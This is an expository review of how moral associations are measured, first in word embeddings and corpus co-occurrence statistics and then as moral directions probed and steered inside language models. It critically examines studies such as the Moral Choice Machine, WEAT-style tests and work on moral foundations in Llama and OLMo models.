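Caliskan and colleagues used pretrained 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, trained on 840 billion words of web text. Four of their comparisons used pleasant and unpleasant words and had a matching IAT. In each row of the table, the group named first was more strongly associated with the pleasant words.

| Target words | Effect size in people | Effect size in GloVe |
|---|---|---|
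| Flowers / insects | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments / weapons | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European-American / African-American names | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Young / old people's names | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The effects in the two columns have the same direction, but their sizes aren't comparable, because the "subjects" in the GloVe test are words rather than people. Caliskan and colleagues reproduced every IAT result they tried, including several on gender. They also found that, across 50 occupations, the closeness of an occupation's vector to those of female words correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in that occupation in the United States.

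None of these tests concerned right and wrong, but the pleasant list contained "freedom" and the unpleasant list contained "abuse", so the measure of pleasantness included some moral vocabulary. Weapons may score badly because they are unpleasant, because people disapprove of violence, or both.

### The Moral Choice Machine

In *The Moral Choice Machine*, Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019) tried to extend association tests from pleasantness to conduct. They computed a score s(w) for about 20,000 verbs from a word2vec model trained on Google News, using positive and negative word lists merged from IAT studies. They labelled the 50 highest-scoring verbs "Dos" and the 50 lowest "Don'ts".

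They then put each verb into ten question templates, such as "Should I …?", "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it polite to …?", each with a yes answer and a no answer. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a program that turns a whole sentence into one vector, supplied the vectors. The moral bias of a question is

bias = cos(question, yes answer) − cos(question, no answer)

and the bias of a verb is the average over the ten templates. "Smile" scored 0.348 and "murder" −0.515. The Dos averaged −0.007 and the Don'ts −0.369, so the boundary between them lay at about −0.2 rather than zero. Across the 100 verbs, the correlation between moral bias and the word-level score was 0.73.

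Nearly all of that 0.73 correlation comes from the gap between the Do and Don't lists, because all the verbs came from the two extremes of the word-level scale. The published averages and standard deviation imply that the correlation would still be about 0.72 if each verb's word-level score were replaced with only its label, Do or Don't. The correlation is therefore almost no evidence that the two methods agree on which of the Don'ts are worse.

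The lists are only partly moral. The Dos include "cuddle", "brunch" and "sightsee". The Don'ts include "torture" and "slander", but also "suppurate", "stink" and "miscount". "Rot" had a worse moral bias (−0.551) than "murder", and the worst score (−0.763) was for "negative", which is rarely a verb. Jentzsch and colleagues checked the lists against AFINN, a lexicon that rates the valence of words from −5 to 5, and found averages of 1.12 for the Dos and −0.90 for the Don'ts. This confirms that the lists differ in valence, which is expected because the words were selected by pleasantness. A test of morality would have to compare wrongs with unpleasant but blameless acts, such as "slander" with "vomit".

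It is also unclear what the cosine between a question and an answer measures. For "What is good behaviour?", the answer "Love your parents" scored 0.29 and "Rob a bank" 0.10. For "What to put in the toaster?", "bread" scored 0.62 and "my hamster" 0.39. Both rankings are sensible, but the toaster example suggests that general knowledge of which things go together may be enough to produce them. The result also does not show what word counts alone can do, because the encoder was trained on supervised tasks as well as text. Later work looked for a moral direction in the space of sentence vectors instead.

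### Tests made straight from counts

To find out what the counts predict, a researcher can skip the embedding and use the counts themselves. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, measure a word's lean towards list A rather than list B by subtracting one PMI from another. The overall frequency of the word C appears in both PMIs and cancels, which leaves

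PMI(A, C) − PMI(B, C) = log [ P(C | A) / P(C | B) ]

P(C | A) is the probability of finding C near a word from list A. Unlike a cosine, the score has a plain meaning, because its exponential is the ratio of P(C | A) to P(C | B). In Wikipedia, "nurse" scores 1.316 with female words as A and male words as B. The exponential of 1.316 is 3.7, so "nurse" is 3.7 times as likely to appear near a female word as near a male one.

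Any single word makes up a tiny part of the text around a list, so the ratio is almost the same as an odds ratio, which has a standard confidence interval. The 95% interval is roughly the score ± 1.96 × √(1/f_A + 1/f_B), where f_A and f_B are the number of times the word appears near lists A and B.

Suppose "disobedience" appears 120 times near condemning words and 40 times near approving words, and that the two lists have the same total number of neighbours. The ratio is 3, so the score is 1.10, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.46. This means the true ratio probably lies between 2.1 and 4.3. If the counts were 12 and 4, the score would still be 1.10, but the interval would run from −0.03 to 2.23, which includes zero. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every occurrence as independent, and one long article about disobedience could supply dozens of occurrences.

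Valentini and colleagues compared this PMI score with WEAT-style scores from embeddings of the same Wikipedia text. For occupations, the correlation with the share of women was 0.71 with word2vec, 0.71 with GloVe and 0.69 with PMI. For first names that both sexes use, the correlations were 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78. PMI, which is computed from simple counts, therefore did about as well as embeddings. In earlier pilot studies cited by Caliskan and colleagues, raw co-occurrence probabilities gave much weaker results, but those studies used a different task and raw probabilities don't correct for chance as PMI does.

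The two approaches differed more on statistical significance. Only two occupations had a significant lean under a permutation test that shuffled the eight female and eight male words, while most had one under the odds-ratio test.

Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018) combine the two approaches in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*. They train word2vec as usual, then use the model's probability that a word pair is real to estimate how strongly the two words co-occur, correcting for words that fit with almost anything. They average these estimates over a list of attribute words to get a first-order score. This score is smoother than a count because short vectors can't reproduce every chance co-occurrence in the corpus.

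The table gives the correlation of each score with the share of women in two sets of occupations. Positive PMI is PMI with negative values set to zero.

| Source of the score | Type of association | 40 occupations | 96 occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive PMI | Second-order (cosine) | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Positive PMI | First-order | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| word2vec | Second-order (cosine) | 0.57 | 0.65 |
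| word2vec | First-order, smoothed | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| GloVe | Second-order (cosine) | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| GloVe | First-order, smoothed | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Rekabsaz and colleagues conclude that first-order scores are consistently better. GloVe is an exception on the smaller set of occupations, and the gaps are slight except with positive PMI.

### What shared neighbours add and hide

The cosine measures second-order association, and Rekabsaz and colleagues examined which shared neighbours produce it. "Midwife", "matron" and "Filipina" were among the words that contributed most to the female lean of "nurse", while the male lean of "CEO" came partly from "billionaire" and "banker". Several of these neighbours are not gendered by definition. A moral score could go wrong in the same way. "Protest" might lie close to a list of condemning words because both appear near "police" and "court", even if no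 writer in the corpus condemned a protest.

However, shared neighbours help with rare words. "Perfidy" may never occur within ten words of "wrong", in which case a direct count gives no useful information. But it probably shares neighbours with "treachery", and an embedding can use them. Valentini and colleagues accept this as an advantage of embeddings. Their remedy for direct counts is to add synonyms and other word forms to the lists until there is enough to count.

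Wang, Xue and Greenwald (2019), in *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?*, tested how much of a WEAT score comes from direct statements. They took Wikipedia and social media text in English and Chinese, deleted the sentences that combined a category name, such as "flower", with a pleasant or unpleasant word, and ran the test again. In most cases the score changed significantly, and it changed more for ethnic groups and countries than for flowers and insects. In English Wikipedia, flowers still scored as more pleasant than insects.

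Wang and colleagues remove whole classes of sentences and regard the association that remains as implicit bias, the kind that people hold without stating it. Second-order association explains what remains without hidden attitudes, and so do sentences that mention roses or wasps without naming a category. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) instead develops a way to trace a test score to particular documents.

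### Frequency, word lists and overstatement

The results of association tests depend on how common a word is, a weakness that could matter a great deal for moral vocabulary. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved this for embeddings that reproduce their table of counts exactly. In word2vec, a frequent word tends to have a longer vector, and cosine similarity divides by that length.

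Suppose "table" is neutral, meaning that it has the same PMI with "good" as with "evil", and therefore the same inner product. Suppose that inner product is 8, and the vectors have lengths of 4 for "table", 5 for "good" and 4 for "evil". The cosine is then 8/20 = 0.40 with "good" and 8/16 = 0.50 with "evil". "Table" seems closer to "evil" only because "good" is more common and so has a longer vector. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that when each attribute list contains one word, a neutral word scores zero only if the two attribute words are equally frequent. They note that pairs such as "man" and "woman" are close to equally frequent, but lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may not be.

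Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings*, demonstrated the problem by shuffling the 1.7 billion words of English Wikipedia into random order five times, training embeddings on each version and averaging the gender scores. Shuffling keeps the frequency of every word but destroys all the associations, so a sound measure should show no gender bias. With both word2vec and GloVe, more frequent words scored as more male, and the effect was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences. The likely cause is that "he" occurs 11.8 million times in Wikipedia and "she" only 3.5 million. The PMI score leaned slightly male throughout but showed no clear trend with frequency.

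The same distortion should affect any test whose attribute lists differ in word frequency. Researchers who build a moral scale from "good" and "right" on one side and "wicked" and "depraved" on the other could match the lists for frequency. They could also run the test on shuffled text to measure how much of the score is unrelated to meaning.

The result also depends on the choice of words. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested "door" against "curtain" and found that "door" was the more male of the two when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but the more female when they were "man" and "woman". The effect size was 2.0 both times, which is the largest possible value. With only one target word on each side, the formula always returns 2 or −2, however small the difference in cosines.

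They reported p-values of zero for these results, but this part of the objection doesn't apply to an exact test. Two target words allow only two splits, so a permutation test that counts ties can't give a p-value below 1/2. The reversal of "door" is harder to dismiss, since longer lists reduce the influence of each attribute word without removing it. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticizes most studies for using short lists and many for including no neutral words for comparison.

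Ethayarajh and colleagues propose a replacement that avoids dividing by the length of the target word's vector. They take the difference between the vectors of two attribute words, scale it to length 1, and compute its inner product with the target word's vector. If the embedding reproduces its counts exactly, the result is a constant times log [ P(w | x) / P(w | y) ], the same log ratio as in the PMI score, where w is the target word and x and y are the attribute words.

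Ethayarajh and colleagues compared words' gender lean in the corpus with their lean in word2vec. For 200 neutral words, the average size of the lean was 0.125 in the corpus and 0.119 in word2vec, so it barely changed. It rose from 0.253 to 0.450 for 68 words with gender stereotypes, such as "nurse", and from 0.231 to 0.522 for 164 words that have a gender by definition, such as "queen". They attribute the increase to second-order association. Their experiments covered only gender, but if the same happens with moral words, "murder" will lie further towards the bad end of an embedding than its direct co-occurrences imply.

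The PMI results are the best evidence against the objection about frequency. PMI scores hardly depend on word frequency, yet they match real occupations and names about as well as embedding scores do, so frequency can't explain those patterns. As for word lists, *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) used much longer ones from LIWC, a psychological dictionary, and again found European-American names more pleasant than African-American ones. It found no clear difference in sentiment between male and female names, so the method doesn't find a bias in every comparison. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) generated its tests automatically instead of using hand-picked lists, and crowd workers judged most of the results consistent with human stereotypes.

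These replies make WEAT credible for broad contrasts between long lists, but much less so for individual words. They don't show that it predicts how a system behaves. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) reports that scores of this kind don't predict bias in systems that use the embeddings. It attributes the test's use for prediction to "a somewhat muddy logical journey" from its original purpose of showing that embeddings can reproduce IAT results.

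### Sentences and contexts

A language model has no single vector for "theft", so the test must put the word in a context. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* places each word in bland sentences, such as "This is Adam" for a name and "This is freedom" for a pleasant word, and applies the WEAT formulas to the sentence vectors. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) describes a test by Kurita and colleagues that also builds sentences from templates.

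This requires choosing which vector stands for the sentence, a choice that doesn't arise with word2vec. For OpenAI's original GPT, the sentence-encoder study used the top-layer vector at the last word. For Google's BERT, it used the vector of a special marker at the start of the sentence, and for an older model called ELMo, an average over all the words. The study also switched to the exact permutation test because its scores didn't always follow a normal curve.

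Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) used pleasantness to evaluate the vectors themselves. Their valence test scores each word by its closeness to pleasant and unpleasant words inside a language model, then correlates the scores with human ratings of the same words. In GPT-2, the result depended on the layer and the surrounding sentence. In the top layer, a few coordinates with very large values masked the valence of words until Wolfe and Caliskan removed the dominant components. A low score on an association test can therefore reflect the shape of the vector space rather than a lack of association.

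### Asking for associations

Researchers can also give a language model a word and ask what comes to mind, rather than reading its vectors. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B in *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations*. They reused about 12,000 cue words from a study of some 90,000 English speakers, in which 100 people had given up to three responses to each cue. They gave the model the same instructions, had it answer each cue 100 times, and set its randomness high enough to match the variety of the human answers. For moral cues, people had also given the model's most frequent response in almost every case, and just under 80% of its ten most frequent responses. The nearest neighbours in a word2vec embedding matched the human responses noticeably less well.

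The responses form a network, with a stronger link between two words the more often one prompts the other. To find the moral associations of every word in it, Xiang and colleagues started with 626 words from a dictionary based on Moral Foundations Theory. On each foundation, a word gets 1 if it names a virtue, −1 if it names a vice and 0 if it is unrelated. They then let the scores spread along the links:

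new scores = α × (weighted scores of the neighbours) + (1 − α) × (starting scores)

Repeating this step brings the scores to stable values. If a vice word with a starting score of −1 were linked only to one neighbour, which had no other links, the vice word would settle at about −0.57 and the neighbour at about −0.43 for α = 0.75. With α = 0.9, they would settle at about −0.53 and −0.47, because a higher α spreads the score further. In the full network, "mother" can influence "life" through "birth".

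The table shows how well the resulting scores correlate with those in a larger dictionary built from crowd workers' judgments.

| Foundation | Network from people | Network from Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Sanctity | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Fairness | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Loyalty | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| All | 0.28 | 0.29 |

These correlations are weak, but the network from people does no better than the one from Llama, so the weakness probably comes from the dictionary or the spreading method rather than the model.

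The two networks differ more in their most negative words, which include "disgusting", "vomit" and "traitor" in the human network and "betrayal", "prejudice" and "discrimination" in Llama's. Xiang and colleagues also compared the responses to the 50 most negative words on each foundation. Depending on the foundation, 67% to 72% of the human responses appeared in a lexicon of emotional words, compared with 54% to 61% of the model's. The human responses were also more often concrete on every foundation, for example 35% compared with 24% for care. Xiang and colleagues suggest that people draw on bodily experience, whereas the model has only text. Post-training is another possible cause. "Immigrant", "homosexual" and "abortion" had much more positive scores in Llama's network than in the human network, as one might expect of an assistant trained to avoid prejudice. A comparison with the base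 model could separate the two explanations, but the study used only the assistant.

*Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2026) also uses corpus counts, to trace how the moral standing of things such as smoking has changed since the 1850s. Word associations can't be collected from people who lived in earlier periods, so the system approximates each period's association network. It adds links between words according to how often they co-occur in texts of the time, and gives each word a vector from a language model such as BERT. A graph neural network then predicts two scores for each word. Moral relevance is the share of the word's associations that are moral terms, and moral polarity is the balance of positive and negative terms among them.

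Ramezani and colleagues compared the predictions with scores from human associations collected between 2011 and 2018. With a corpus of 400 million words of American English, the correlation was 0.67 for relevance (937 words) and 0.68 for polarity (843 words). With *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.67. A correlation of 0.67 accounts for about 45% of the variation. Not all of that is due to co-occurrence, because the system also uses modern human associations and a language model's vectors. Ramezani and colleagues added the vectors because they consider co-occurrence statistics noisy predictors of how concepts are related.

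They dealt with valence more carefully than the earlier association tests did. Across 20,788 words, valence correlated at 0.45 with moral polarity and −0.14 with moral relevance, so neither score merely measures pleasantness. When they matched each disease with a word of similar valence, the diseases still had higher moral relevance and more negative polarity. They also used the way people wrote about the two sides in a war to try to predict which side lost. Moral polarity was a significant predictor (p = 0.036) and sentiment was not (p = 0.41), although the model was right only 59% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

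Finally, Ramezani and colleagues asked whether a high moral relevance score simply means that a word often appears near moral words. "Cigarettes" might occur beside "law" and "regulation" long before anyone thinks smoking is wrong. Across all words and periods, moral relevance had a correlation of 0.53 with a measure of such co-occurrence. The correlation was 0.08 for 135 diseases and 0.04 for 54 political figures, and neither was distinguishable from zero. For these two groups, co-occurrence with moral words is therefore a poor guide to the system's estimate of moral relevance. Ramezani and colleagues conclude that their system detects moral associations beyond co-occurrence with moral words.

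## Moral concepts observed inside language models

After the Moral Choice Machine, some of the same researchers looked for a single direction from wrong to right inside a language model. Later studies looked for separate directions for care, fairness and the other moral foundations. These studies all examine trained models and do not count words in the training text.

### One direction from wrong to right

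In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into question templates such as "Should I …?" and averaged BERT's sentence vectors for each verb. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these averages varied most, and called it the moral direction. The moral score of a phrase is the inner product of its vector with this direction, scaled so that "kill people" scores −1.

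The moral direction accounted for 25.64% of the variation among the vectors, and the next few components were only weakly related to right and wrong. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, which the Moral Choice Machine had used, the leading component accounted for only 12.11%, and no single direction stood out.

To compare the scores with human judgment, Schramowski and colleagues asked 29 students 117 yes-or-no questions. Some questions used a bare verb, such as "kill", and others added context, as in "kill time". The context changed the students' answers significantly, so a useful score has to handle phrases as well as verbs. A second group answered through the crowdworking site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues report in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* that BERT's scores correlated with data from this research at 0.79.

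The choice of verbs weakens this result. Schramowski and colleagues took them from the Moral Choice Machine's findings, which had ranked verbs by pleasantness, so PCA may have found pleasantness again.

It is also unclear how much of the direction comes from pretraining, because the sentence vectors came from a version of BERT with extra training on labelled pairs of sentences. Hämmerl and colleagues repeated the method in five languages, using models with and without such training. For models without it, they averaged the vectors of all the words and word fragments in a sentence. The table gives the correlation between model scores and human answers. XLM-R and mBERT are multilingual models, and "single-language" means a separate model for each language.

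| Model | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, averaged | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.62 |
| XLM-R, averaged | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Single-language, averaged | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| XLM-R, extra training | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Single-language, extra training | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The extra training, which used sentence pairs labeled for whether one implies or contradicts the other, made the method work in every language. This may have helped because word counts can leave opposites close together, as in the four-word example, and learning about contradictions could push them apart. The high correlations are therefore poor evidence about what a model learns from predicting text alone. Low correlations don't prove that moral information is missing, because PCA finds only the largest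 contrast and the one between right and wrong might be smaller.

Hämmerl and colleagues also scored film subtitles in two languages and inspected the translated pairs whose scores differed most. XLM-R gave the German phrase "Pures Gift" (pure poison) a score of 0.65, probably because "Gift" looks like the English word "gift". It gave "Traitors ... like you!" 0.72, perhaps because "like you" sounds friendly. These are among the worst cases, but more generally, single words tended to dominate the score and negation caused errors. On a moral foundations questionnaire, the models' scores differed between languages, but not in the way average human answers differ between countries.

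### Five foundations in fourteen models

Yu and colleagues derived five directions from scenarios, one for each moral foundation. They then tested the directions on a different kind of text, using Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They kept only posts with one label and high agreement among the labellers. If the care direction works, posts about care should score higher on it than non-moral posts.

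They measure separation with a standardized Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other's, divided by the typical spread within a group. For two bell curves of the same width, this equals the gap between their averages in standard deviations.

Yu and colleagues found separation in all 35 combinations of the seven base models and five foundations, with distances from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority was the easiest foundation to separate (median 0.39) and loyalty the hardest (0.24).

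The separation is weak, especially at the lower end. Two bell curves 0.16 standard deviations apart overlap by about 94%, and even at 0.71 they overlap by about 72%. Yu and colleagues also report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen moral post outscores a randomly chosen non-moral one. Guessing gives 0.50. All 35 cases were above 0.55, but the median was 0.56 for loyalty and only 0.61 for authority, which is poor for a moral classifier.

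Yu and colleagues also reported only the best layer in each case, the one with the largest distance among those where moral posts scored higher than non-moral ones. Choosing the best of dozens of layers using the same posts that produce the figures inflates them. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, moral posts scored lower than non-moral posts in a third of the layers, averaged over the foundations. However, Reddit posts are much messier than one-sentence scenarios, so they were a harder test of the directions than more scenarios would have been.

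To see what the directions consist of, Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked the ten features closest to each moral direction in the layers they sampled, found the web passages that activated each feature most, and asked GPT-5.1 to describe them. Experts in Moral Foundations Theory checked the descriptions and corrected about 8%.

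Care split into several features, including ones for physical suffering and emotional distress. Other labels fit their features less closely. One "authority" feature was active for job titles such as "assistant professor", and another for advice on clearing clutter. Yu and colleagues could not confidently label any feature as loyalty, which they attribute to the small sample of 50,000 documents. Many of these features look like topics or styles of writing, as one would expect if much of the geometry came from words that share contexts.

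### Base models and their assistant versions

Post-training affected moral geometry differently across the seven pairs of models. It strengthened the separation for care in Llama-3.1-8B by 0.35 and for sanctity in Mistral-7B by 0.25. In Qwen2.5-7B, it weakened the separation for all five foundations, by 0.09 to 0.34. Llama-3.1-70B barely changed. A method that predicts the geometry from pretraining counts would therefore make larger errors for some assistants than for others.

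Yu and colleagues measured each change at the layer where the base model scored highest. Because they chose the layer this way, its score was likely to fall somewhat even if post-training had no overall effect. This makes the decline in Qwen less convincing and the increases in Llama and Mistral more convincing. The directions also became more consistent in Llama, where the share of layers with the wrong order fell from 33% to 4% in the 8B model and from 25% to 3% in the 70B model.

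The effect of steering differed between model families in a similar way. Steering strength is the size of the added vector relative to the typical length of the model's own vectors, and the slope is the change in a questionnaire score per unit of strength. After post-training, the slope rose from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B, but fell by a factor of two to four in the Qwen models. At 0.20, the greatest strength in the main experiment, a slope of 1.42 moves the score by about 0.28 points on a five-point scale.

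Steering succeeded in 68 of 70 cases, but the standard for success was lenient. A case passed if the score rose almost linearly with the strength of the push in at least one layer. Small pushes in any direction usually change a model's output almost linearly, and a random direction has roughly an even chance of raising the score. With dozens of layers to choose from, many random directions might pass too. Comparing the slopes with those of random directions would make the result more informative.

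A second steering experiment is a better test, because theory predicted the results and Yu and colleagues had already chosen the layer. They steered the models along the direction from authority to care and gave them a questionnaire about general values. This should raise scores for universalism and benevolence and lower scores for tradition and conformity. Across the 14 models, 64 of 84 changes had the predicted sign, compared with 42 expected by chance, though the 84 results aren't independent because some scores combine others. On a single question about political views, only four models' answers moved in the predicted direction, and several others did not change.

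Steering did little damage to general ability. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models that Yu and colleagues tested at strengths up to 0.20.

### Six directions in the OLMo models

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured the angles between moral directions in three base models from the research institute Ai2: OLMo-2 1B, OLMo-2 7B and OLMoE-1B-7B. Unlike the other two, OLMoE-1B-7B sends each token through only 8 of 64 subnetworks per layer.

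Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated pairs of sentences for six moral foundations, the usual five plus liberty. Each pair had one moral sentence and one neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. A linear probe for each foundation was trained on 32 pairs, with each sentence represented by the average of its vectors. The probe's weights gave the direction for that foundation.

The probes were almost always right, even at the first layer. The test sets were tiny, and a perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79%. Still, moral information is clearly present in averaged vectors. PCA probably failed on such vectors in Hämmerl and colleagues' tests because it had no labels to identify the relevant contrast.

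In a middle layer of OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine between pairs of moral directions was 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees, so the directions were partly aligned. Reblitz-Richardson built six more probes in the same way for sentiment, formality of style, grammatical correctness, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013, so they were almost at right angles. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the moral directions share a specifically moral component, at least compared with these six concepts.

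That component could instead be emotional charge, since sentences about cruelty and betrayal are more emotional than their neutral partners. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and describes a suitable control using emotional but non-moral sentences, but did not run it. Another weakness of the comparison is that tense, number and topic are unrelated, whereas the six foundations all belong to one domain. Six kinds of illness or six sports might share a component too. The gap between 0.26 and 0.013 shows that the moral directions have something in common, but doesn't show what it is.

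The size of the common component also depends on the method. When Reblitz-Richardson compared the six non-moral concepts with one pool of neutral sentences, instead of giving each concept its own matched set, their average cosine rose from 0.013 to 0.53. For the moral directions at the first layer, the average cosine was 0.22 with probe weights and 0.41 with differences between averages.

The direction for a single foundation also depends heavily on the text used to compute it. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed all six directions in OLMo-2 7B from 30 scenarios that psychologists had written and tested on people. The cosine between the new and original directions was 0.19 for care and 0.07 for authority. With the same method, directions for different foundations within the original dataset had an average cosine of 0.41, so they were more alike than directions for the same foundation from different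 datasets. Some of the difference between datasets is noise, because each new direction came from only five scenarios, but the result casts doubt on the idea that a model has a single care direction.

### When the directions form

Ai2 published copies of OLMo-2 1B from early in its training, so Reblitz-Richardson could follow the directions as they formed. The table gives averages over the layers with the most stable directions.

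| Training step | Average cosine | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 0.96–0.98 |

The average cosine came close to its peak by step 2,000, reached it around step 5,000 and then slowly declined. Reblitz-Richardson infers that the model sets the layout of its moral concepts early, well before the probes reach their full accuracy. But accuracy was already 0.97 at step 5,000, so the gap is short. An average over 15 pairs also can't show that the layout stayed the same, because some pairs could move closer while others moved apart. The results better support the conclusion that the common component forms early.

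This timing fits the theory of word embeddings, in which the strongest patterns in the counts emerge first. It fits equally well with any account in which a model learns broad distinctions before fine ones.

### Dilemmas

Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether a moral dilemma is a combination of its parts. In one scenario, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. The test used 20 such scenarios for each of the 15 pairs of foundations, and a probe learned to separate each set from neutral sentences.

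The care and authority directions together define a plane. If the direction for care–authority dilemmas lay entirely within that plane, the plane would explain 100% of it. On average, the plane defined by a dilemma's own two foundations explained about 12% of the dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for planes from unrelated foundations and 0.1% for a random vector. The 12% uses the best layer for each dilemma, and the average over all layers was 9%. Dilemmas that shared a foundation also had more similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.27 compared with 0.20 for the rest.

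Reblitz-Richardson interprets the unexplained 88% as a representation of moral conflict itself, though the paper's results suggest that part of it reflects writing style. Dilemma directions clustered separately from foundation directions, but the gap vanished when the analysis kept only the space that the six foundation directions span. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the gap to style, because the dilemmas are brief stories and the other sentences are plain statements. Noise from training each probe on only 16 pairs would also add to the 88%. To isolate conflict, one could compare dilemmas with stories in which care and authority favor the same act.

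### Is it corpus statistics?

Reblitz-Richardson states that the structure of the moral directions reflects corpus statistics, but neither the paper nor its appendices contain any corpus counts. If the claim were established, it would largely explain where moral geometry comes from.

The claim rests on agreement between models. OLMo-2 and OLMoE have different architectures but similar training data, and the angles between moral directions are similar in both. This makes the architecture an unlikely cause and leaves the data as a candidate. However, all three models also processed the same test sentences, which Claude wrote. If Claude uses similar words to write about loyalty and authority, the directions for loyalty and authority will be close in any model that represents similar words similarly.

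Even if models agree because of their training data, their agreement can't separate the effect of pair counts from that of word order or whole arguments in the same text.

The accuracy at the first layer is the paper's best indirect evidence for the role of individual words. The vectors there combine little information from across the sentence, and averaging them discards most of the remaining word order. If a probe can already recognize each foundation at this layer, it is probably relying mostly on vocabulary. That makes a link with word counts plausible for these sentences, though it doesn't predict any particular angle.

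### Do human moral categories reappear?

The two studies seem to disagree, mostly because they test different things. Yu and colleagues test whether a model can tell the moral foundations apart, and conclude that language models separate them in a way that aligns with human judgment. Reblitz-Richardson tests whether the foundations form individualizing and binding groups, as moral psychology predicts, and finds no evidence that they do.

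An appendix to Yu and colleagues' paper is largely consistent with Reblitz-Richardson's findings on the groups. It measures the distance in each model between the Reddit posts for every pair of foundations. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, although theory groups it with care. Sanctity was far from the other foundations in 12 models, although theory groups it with loyalty and authority. Loyalty and authority were close in all 14, at distances between 0.06 and 0.27. In the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B, loyalty and authority were 0.07 apart, while sanctity and authority were 0.82 apart.

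These results also weaken the paper's claim that the foundations are highly separable, since loyalty and authority hardly separate. Yu and colleagues suggest that pretraining and post-training both reward compliance, which would bring fairness, loyalty and authority closer together. Post-training can't be the whole explanation, because loyalty and authority are also close in the seven base models.

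Reblitz-Richardson's test of the two groups could not have reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05, because six foundations divide into two groups of three in only ten ways, which makes the smallest possible p-value 0.10. In OLMo-2 1B, the p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, so the predicted grouping ranked fourth of the ten at best. These results provide no evidence for the groups, but they can't rule out a small effect.

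Reblitz-Richardson instead emphasizes a link between care and sanctity, which a clustering algorithm grouped together at 10 of 16 layers, and suggests that both concern protecting something vulnerable. The published cosines for OLMo-2 1B don't support this.

| Pair | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty–authority | 0.264 | 0.329 | 0.415 |
| Liberty–authority | 0.333 | 0.324 | 0.393 |
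| Fairness–authority | 0.224 | 0.292 | 0.278 |
| Fairness–care | 0.148 | 0.264 | 0.246 |
| Care–sanctity | 0.201 | 0.229 | 0.195 |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 0.216 | 0.262 | 0.262 |

Care and sanctity are less similar than the average pair at all three layers. In the middle and last layers, they are the two foundations least similar to the rest, so the algorithm may have paired them only because they were left over. The other rows match Yu and colleagues' findings that loyalty is close to authority and that fairness is closer to authority than to care. Two studies with different models and texts therefore suggest a similar arrangement, with care and sanctity at the edges and the other foundations between them. Liberty also belongs to the middle group in the OLMo models, perhaps because people write about freedom and authority in the same passages.

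The studies still differ on how distinct the foundations are. Loyalty and authority almost merge in Yu and colleagues' results but are 65 to 75 degrees apart in the OLMo models. Several differences in method could explain this.

| | Yu and colleagues | Reblitz-Richardson |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 14, from four families | 3 base models, from one family |
| Text behind each direction | About 200 scenarios | 32 sentence pairs |
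| Comparison text | Breaches of convention, or other foundations | Matched neutral sentences |
| Vector for a text | Last word or word fragment | Average over the text |
| Direction | Difference between averages | Probe weights |
| Relation between foundations | Distance between groups of Reddit posts | Angle between directions |

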